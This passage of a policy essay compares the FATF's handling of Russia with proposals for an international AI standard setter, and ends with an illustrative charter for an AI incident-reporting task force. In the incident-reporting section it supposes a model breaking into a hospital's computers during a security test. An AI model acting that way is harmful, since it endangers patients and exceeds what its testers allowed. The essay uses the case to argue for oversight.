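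Suspension also has limits. In a statement reprinted a year later in FATF (2024), the members told Russia that it must still apply the standard and pay its contributions. Russia also kept its full rights in the Eurasian regional body. The members consider at every plenary whether to lift or change the restrictions, and in June 2026 the FATF confirmed that the suspension stands. Russia lost its influence over the rules while still having to follow them, which suited members who wanted to punish the government without leaving a gap in the system.

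Ukraine wanted the FATF to go further and blacklist Russia, citing among other things its arms trade with North Korea and Iran. The members declined at the October 2024 plenary. The Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* reported that listing required all members to agree. UNN's *FATF refuses to blacklist Russia at Ukraine's request* cites Reuters sources who named China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa among the opponents. One source said the members had postponed the decision in order to collect more evidence. The FATF would not comment.

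In *Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia*, Ukraine's Ministry of Finance accused Russia of pressuring these governments, including by threatening to change commercial and defence arrangements with India. Ukraine is a party to the dispute, and those governments had their own reasons to trade with Russia and to dislike a precedent that might one day be applied to them.

Opponents of listing Russia also had a respectable argument. The FATF normally lists countries for weaknesses in their systems against financial crime, and Russia had done well in its last evaluation, in 2019. RUSI's *Blacklisting Russia Should be a Priority for the FATF* quotes a writer who feared that listing Russia would confirm the suspicion that the FATF is a political body. The article favours listing, and notes that the FATF still presents itself as technical although it has become a global watchdog.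 Keatinge had argued in *Technical Decisions on Iran have made the Financial Action Task Force Political* that the FATF's technical approach was becoming increasingly politicised as governments used the threat of economic harm to change Iran's behaviour. Members can therefore expect complaints about politics whether or not they list a country.

The EU then acted alone. In December 2025 the European Commission found three serious faults in Russia's system. The unit that receives banks' reports answers directly to the president, information on who owns companies had become harder to obtain, and the rules on crypto assets fell short of the FATF's standard. Since Russia was on neither FATF list, the Commission had to create a new category for countries whose FATF membership is suspended. The regulation that the European Commission (2026) published on 9 January lists only Russia in this category.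 European banks must now apply the same enhanced checks to Russia as to countries on the FATF's lists.

The EU could thus enforce the FATF's standard where the FATF would not, but only for its own banks. A bank in Dubai or Istanbul does not have to follow EU rules, but it might well have followed a call from the FATF. Keatinge told Politico in 2024 that the FATF was "fractured in matters of geopolitics" and that countries opposed to Russia should turn to sanctions instead (RUSI, *Ukraine rails against decision to exclude Russia from anti-money laundering blacklist*, 2024).

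The FATF's voting rule was a greater obstacle to blacklisting Russia than its lack of a treaty. The Council of Europe, which has a treaty, expelled Russia within three weeks of the invasion because its ministers could do so by a two-thirds majority. The UN also has a treaty, but it can expel a member only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. If the FATF's members had agreed in 2019 that a large majority could list a country, they could have blacklisted Russia without changing the FATF's legal form. But they might also have lost China or India, which had joined a body where other members couldn't outvote them.

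Russia still behaves as if the FATF's opinion matters. Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of its central bank, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that Ukraine had proposed Russia for the FATF's lists fourteen times, in her view without formal grounds. According to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026), she said that the bank was preparing very seriously for an evaluation in 2028 because trade with friendly countries depended on it. A week later, President Putin told an investment forum that Russia follows the international standards against money laundering, according to РИА Новости's *Путин* (2026). Banks in the friendly countries Polyakova mentioned would still read a bad report, even though their governments had refused to blacklist Russia.

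## Starting an AI standard setter small

An AI standard setter modelled on the FATF would be an international body that writes rules for advanced AI, which governments then put into their own law. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an international AI organisation that would begin as a forum for policy debate and take on regulation as support for it grew. It concluded that a body with binding powers would suit the task better, but that governments would not accept one until they had settled its purpose, membership and subject. When the G7 leaders created the FATF in July 1989, they had settled its purpose and subject, and they promised only a report.

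### Who has proposed the FATF as a model, and for what

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four bodies that governments might create. They cite the FATF as a precedent for one of these, which would set safety standards for advanced AI, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They consider the FATF's kind of monitoring more intrusive than letting countries report on themselves, but less so than sending inspectors into data centres. They also say that many countries outside the FATF adopt its standards because they see them as in their own interest. That is at best half the explanation, because the FATF's blacklist of 2000 also put pressure on countries to comply.

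*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a fuller plan, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. It would first agree with national regulators on minimum standards, such as licences for companies that train very large models and for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. It would then check whether a country had these standards in law and could enforce them, much as FATF examiners judge whether a country's system achieves eleven defined outcomes. Certified countries would refuse to import goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

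The organisation could make these trade bans a condition of the certificate. Governments usually need the political will to punish a rule-breaker, and each would rather leave it to the others. With this condition, a government that did not enforce the rules would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could break down if a large market left.

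The certification plan is stricter than the FATF's system. Under the plan, every country is excluded until it qualifies, while under the FATF's system a country can do business normally unless it is listed. In late 2026, only 21 jurisdictions are on the FATF's two lists.

Other writers borrow smaller parts:

- Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, takes the FATF as a template for turning a G7 initiative into a global one. He compares government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, with the financial intelligence units that receive banks' reports.
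- SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, would have members review one another's AI regulators. Companies would vote too, but states together would hold twice the companies' share.
- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a suggestion by Lennart Heim and colleagues that governments could coordinate oversight of computing power in this way without a formal treaty.
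- *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the monitoring of bank payments with the monitoring of how people use trained models. It finds this a closer match than drug safety or aviation reporting.

Most of these proposals are modelled on the FATF as it has been since 2000, with evaluations, lists and about two hundred jurisdictions. They contain less about the task force of 1990, which had sixteen members and a written standard. Trager and colleagues, who do discuss how to begin, want governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit and leave the standards for later. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, adds that a few major players with a very partial consensus could start it. The FATF's members instead wrote the standard first and hired staff more than a year later. The advantage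 of this order is that governments know what the organisation is for before they argue about who controls it.

### The case for a treaty first

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes beginning with binding law. Its treaty would require strict oversight of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Auditors would examine each model, as well as its developer's management and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The paper objects that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and that competition could lead states to neglect safety.

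The FATF's history supports part of this argument. For six years, its first text let a member comply without requiring any bank to report suspicions. Rivals also had less at stake, since a country with lax laundering rules gained some deposits, while a country that secretly trained a much stronger model might gain a military advantage. A recommendation can't give rivals much assurance that no one is secretly training such a model. Ho and colleagues expect fear of hidden cheating to make states especially reluctant to join such agreements, and they point out that negotiations over inspection often fail. A treaty with verification is probably the right instrument for limiting training itself.

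A treaty limiting AI computation would be a slow way to start, because nobody has agreed where the limit should be. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the first threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and some researchers want governments to revise the threshold every couple of months. The Vienna Convention took almost two years to enter into force, although it dealt with a crime that hardly any government defended.

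A treaty can also look like an attempt to freeze the current ranking of powers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. It also argues that the later non-proliferation treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

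Governments can negotiate a treaty and set standards through a small group at the same time. In 1990 they were still ratifying the Vienna Convention while the task force drafted its recommendations. A small group could write rules on AI reporting and testing while diplomats negotiate limits on training, provided that nobody uses the group's work as an excuse to abandon the negotiations.

### What exists in late 2026

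The G7 launched its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published principles and a code of conduct that October, as Shankar recounts. The code sets out how organisations that develop advanced AI should manage its risks. In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework for companies to report how they apply the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their experts test models together and compare methods.

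In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which was set up to write rules. A scientific panel of forty experts assesses evidence, and governments discuss policy in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

| | Members | Written standard | Deadline | Self-assessment | Peer review of governments | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
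| FATF at nine months (April 1990) | 16 | Forty Recommendations | April 1990, met | None | None | French officials |
| FATF at two years (July 1991) | 26 | The same | A new three-year term, to 1994 | First questionnaire | Agreed but not begun | None of its own |
| FATF at three years (July 1992) | 28 | The same, with explanatory notes | All members examined by mid-1994 | Second, better questionnaire | First four countries examined | Small unit at the OECD |
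| G7 Hiroshima process (from May 2023) | 7 countries and the EU | Code of conduct for developers | None for governments | By companies, from 2025 | Not part of the design | The OECD runs the reporting |
| Network of AI institutes (from November 2024) | 10 at launch | None; joint tests and shared methods | None | Not part of the design | Not part of the design | Members coordinate |
| UN panel and dialogue (from August 2025) | All UN members; 40 experts on the panel | None | Yearly panel report | Not part of the design | Not part of the design | UN staff |

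The G7 wrote its AI code in five months, faster than the FATF wrote the Forty Recommendations, so slow drafting probably doesn't explain what is missing. The main difference is that the FATF's members wrote their recommendations for themselves and within a year were filling in questionnaires about their own laws, whereas the G7 governments wrote their code for companies, and it is the companies that fill in the questionnaires.

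Each AI initiative also has something the others lack. The G7 process has a written standard, the institutes have people who know how to test models, and the UN dialogue includes China and most other countries.

China proposed its own body, a World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, argues for a UN-centred system. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2023 certification plan, so the two camps are not entirely separate.

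In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call for stronger controls on the most advanced AI models. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that over 20 leaders supported the call and mentioned a possible UN-backed institution. By October more than 30 countries, most of them European, supported it, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). The signatories want mandatory testing before release, common standards and incident reporting. They also propose exploring a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of ability.

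Some people doubt that a new body is needed. Komaitis would rather build expertise in many places and connect it, the way separate organisations handle the internet's technical standards and address numbers. Finlay (2026) says in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that we already have the roadmap. A small task force fits these views better than a global regulator would, because it can use the institutes' experts without interfering with the UN's work.

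### Who convenes, and are the United States and China both in?

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compared three groups that could write AI safety standards, using ratings that are her judgements rather than measurements.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
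| The United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad membership, like that of the main industrial AI standards committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The G7 is the obvious convener because it set up the Financial Action Task Force, but it is less united than it was in 1989. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for American leadership at the time of the 2026 summit. Five days earlier, the Trump administration had used export controls to force his company's newest models offline. President Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger, but called the move "strictly nationalist".

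The larger problem is that a small AI standard setter would leave out China, one of the two leading AI powers. The FATF didn't admit China until 2007, eighteen years after the Paris summit, but it could work without China until then because most of the big financial centres of 1989 were in the G7 or accepted the G7's invitation to join. Ho and colleagues warn that a club of like-minded countries decides more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later. The FATF did enlist China, Russia and India, but by then their banks needed access to markets where its standard already applied.

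A group that includes both the United States and China is therefore worth a serious attempt, on a subject where both would gain. If either refuses, the others could start without it and keep a seat open. The attempt has probably failed if either government sends diplomats but no technical officials, or if the members are still arguing about who belongs when the first draft is due.

### A narrow first task with a date

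Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026) lists three candidates: common safety standards, testing before release, and incident reporting within 72 hours.

Testing matters most, but the science cannot yet support a pass mark. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. In 2024 the British institute said that tests could not certify a system as safe. A group that started with testing might spend its nine months arguing about methods.

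Incident reporting needs less agreement, because no government has to decide whether a model was safe to build. Suppose a company in one country finds that its model broke into a hospital's computers in another country during a security test. The company tells a national office, which tells its counterpart abroad. The counterpart then warns the hospital and others using the same software. Fort also thinks plans for responding to incidents are a suitable subject for a group that includes the United States and China. The weakness of incident reporting is that it starts after something has gone wrong.

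The deadline and who sets it matter as much as the subject. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of leading AI companies, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). But they had no power to order anyone to meet that date, whereas the G7 leaders of 1989 set a deadline for their own officials. A founder should worry if the deadline moves, or if copyright, jobs and military drones enter the draft before the first rule is finished.

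### Rules for governments or for companies?

Companies can move quickly and know their own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to Geo News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a US regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under a government agency. Companies would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

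But a company can leave a voluntary scheme when it becomes expensive, and new competitors never have to join. Komaitis adds that governments already risk depending on the companies they want to regulate for evidence. Rules for governments take longer, but they become national law, which binds every company in the country. An American regulator would complement these rules, since an international task force needs national offices to talk to.

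Setting standards for governments rather than companies also protects companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues fear that countries would use an international monitor to learn about rivals' leading companies. If an AI standard setter used the FATF's method, foreign examiners would question a country's supervisors and read its laws, and they would not need a copy of any company's model.

After a year, each government should be able to name the law it relies on and the official who receives reports. If most can name only a company's promise, the standard was addressed to the wrong people.

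### A host for the secretariat

The OECD already runs the G7's AI reporting and has housed the FATF's staff for 35 years. China's absence from the OECD may be an objection, although China, India and Russia all joined the FATF even though it is based there. A UN agency would look more neutral, but Fort reports that critics accuse the UN's telecommunication agency of lax procedures that let through political or poor proposals, and that some big American companies have stopped taking part. The industrial standards bodies ISO and IEC are more respected technically, but they usually revise a standard only every five years and sell most of their texts.

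Staff from a national AI institute could start the work next month, as French officials did for the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. This arrangement is reasonable for the first year but becomes awkward afterwards, when other members wonder whose interests the staff serve.

Cost should not be the deciding factor. In 2019 the FATF spent €6.2 million on 39 staff, or about €160,000 each. Twelve people at that rate would cost €1.9 million a year, although good AI specialists can earn much more in industry. It would be a warning sign if the secretariat couldn't pay its own experts and borrowed most of them from one government or from AI companies.

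### Questionnaires before visits

The FATF started with a questionnaire in 1990–91, agreed on visits while the consequences were mild, and examined France in January 1992. If the founder of an AI standard setter sent examiners at once, governments would have to accept outside judgement before they had any laws to show.

An AI task force should follow the same order as the FATF but ask better questions. The FATF let members say that they intended to act, and it learned little from their answers. Governments could instead state how many incident reports they received, how long each took to reach other countries, and what the office did with them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index by researchers outside government, already grades countries partly from membership lists, meeting documents and joint statements, and it counts whether they take part in joint evaluations. A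 secretariat could check governments' answers against such records. But the index also gives credit for hosting a conference, which shows how easily a grade can reward attendance.

If every government gives itself full marks on the questionnaire and none will set a date for the first visit, governments are using the questionnaire in place of checks.

### A fixed term

A short mandate like the FATF's early ones makes it easier for hesitant governments to join, but harder to hire good staff and plan reviews than under an open-ended one. Two or three years would be long enough for an AI task force to write a text, collect answers and examine some members.

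The founders of an AI standard setter need to say what happens if its members cannot agree to renew it. They should also be suspicious of a renewal that adds new tasks while the old ones are unfinished.

### An illustrative charter

The following text is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and another founder could defend different numbers.

**Charter of a Task Force on AI Incidents**

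1. **Task.** The members will write at most 15 recommendations on how governments receive, share and act on reports of serious AI incidents.
2. **Deadline.** They will publish the text nine months after their first meeting.
3. **Members.** Fourteen governments begin the work, including the United States and China. Others may apply from month 12 if they accept the recommendations.
4. **Scope.** The recommendations cover civilian AI. A list of no more than six kinds of event defines a serious incident, and the members review it every six months.
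5. **Reporting.** Each member will require its AI companies to report a serious incident to a named national office within 72 hours. That office will warn affected members within another 24 hours.
6. **Secrets.** No member has to hand over a model, its code or trade secrets.
7. **Self-assessment.** In month 15 each member will answer the same 20 questions, with evidence, and publish its answers.
8. **Peer review.** Visits begin in month 18 and cover all members by month 36. Three examiners from different countries make each visit, and every member supplies three examiners over the period.
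9. **Decisions.** The members adopt recommendations by consensus. Eleven votes are enough to admit a member, publish a criticism or renew a recommendation. A member does not vote on its own case.
10. **Expiry of rules.** Each recommendation lapses after two years unless the members renew it.
11. **Secretariat.** Twelve staff work inside an existing organisation, which has no say in the decisions. Each member pays €250,000 a year, or €3.5 million in all.
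12. **Term.** The task force ends after 36 months unless eleven members vote to continue it after a published review.
13. **Legal effect.** This charter creates no rights or obligations under international law.

The fifth article is stricter than the FATF's 1990 equivalent, which let countries choose between permitting and requiring reports. The eighth prevents a repeat of the imbalance in the FATF's first round, when three countries supplied more than a third of the examiners. The tenth responds to how slowly the FATF corrected its charity rule. In the illustration, a mistaken rule disappears unless enough members defend it, but a good rule could disappear the same way.

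The voting rule is the article most likely to cause trouble, because the United States and China might both refuse to join a body that can publicly criticise them over their objections. The founders could give up this article and keep the rest, but the body then couldn't publicly criticise the two members whose companies matter most.

### Where the analogy is weakest

The task force of 1989 could build on the Vienna Convention, the Basel principles and a few national laws. An AI standard setter would also have some law to build on. The World Internet Conference lists the EU's AI Act, Chinese rules on generative AI and a Council of Europe convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. But that convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it doesn't define a dangerous model the way the Vienna Convention defined money laundering.

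National AI laws also leave out much of what worries governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excluded defence and national security from its survey because laws often exempt them and the relevant rules are frequently unpublished. A civilian standard would leave out the same areas, whereas the FATF's rules have no comparable exemption for military bank accounts.

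The lack of an agreed crime to target is a more serious problem. Finance ministers in 1989 disagreed about bank secrecy, but none wanted to be seen as helping drug traffickers. Most governments want more AI, and want their own companies to lead in it. They can agree that a model should not hack into a hospital's systems, but not on how much risk of that is acceptable. This is another reason to begin with incidents, where the harm is plain, but also a reason to doubt that the standard would expand to training and release as easily as the FATF's expanded beyond drug money.

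Launderers need banks and banks need licences, so a government can reach millions of customers through a few thousand firms. Cloud companies and the developers that sell access to their models could be similar gatekeepers for AI. *Beyond Training* treats them much as the FATF treats banks, and notes that financial monitoring keeps working despite evasion only because of the FATF, its evaluations and the Egmont Group, which links financial intelligence units. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts the warning by Heim and colleagues that a developer could split a training run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold, much as a launderer deposits $9,000 at a time.

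The comparison fails for anyone who doesn't need an intermediary. A company with its own data centre can train a model without a cloud provider noticing. Trager and colleagues point out that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. A person can therefore download an openly published model and use it on private machines, where no intermediary sees the use. The nearest thing to a gatekeeper is then the company that decides whether to publish the model, and it makes that decision only once.

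A grey list for AI would also work differently, because it would not have banks to enforce it. Shankar suggests that countries could restrict access to advanced models or cloud services where AI use is risky, but says that the G7 would first need to align its policies on AI and data. Such a list would mainly hurt countries that buy AI. The FATF has never had an effective penalty for the United States, and an AI task force would have two members it could not effectively penalize.

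### Can AI wait for gradual growth?

If an AI task force began in January 2027 and kept to the FATF's timetable, it would publish its first standard in October 2027 and examine its first member in mid-2029. Reporting would become compulsory around the end of 2033, and the task force's mandate would become open-ended in 2056.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that most of that timetable would be too slow for AI. When ARC Prize launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to the company's models, and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. That rise took less time than the FATF's first nine months. One benchmark can exaggerate progress, but METR, an independent evaluator, found a broader acceleration. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*,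 it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

Delay may also do more lasting damage in AI than it did in finance. Authorities can still use a late money laundering rule to catch future launderers, but a better AI rule cannot retrieve the copies people have already made of a dangerous model.

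The FATF finished its first standard only seven months after its first meeting, and its rules on terrorist money took seven weeks. It was slow later, when parliaments had to pass laws and governments with something to lose held out. An AI task force could avoid some of this delay by asking members to use powers they already have. The American government needed no new treaty or act of Congress to force Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. The task force could recommend that governments with such powers warn the others when they use them, and that could take effect within weeks.

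This reply works for reporting and warning, but not for limits on development, where few governments have suitable powers and the strongest least want to use them. It also means that an AI task force should start small in a different way from the FATF, which kept its members by making the rules soft and tightening them over six years. An AI task force can begin with few members, few staff and a single subject, but the duty on that subject needs to be firm from the start, because the models will have changed several times before a second version of the rules is ready. A firm duty gives the United States and China less reason to join than Switzerland had in 1989. If they won't accept even a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, the other governments will find out within nine months and can put their effort into a treaty or into rules for their own markets.
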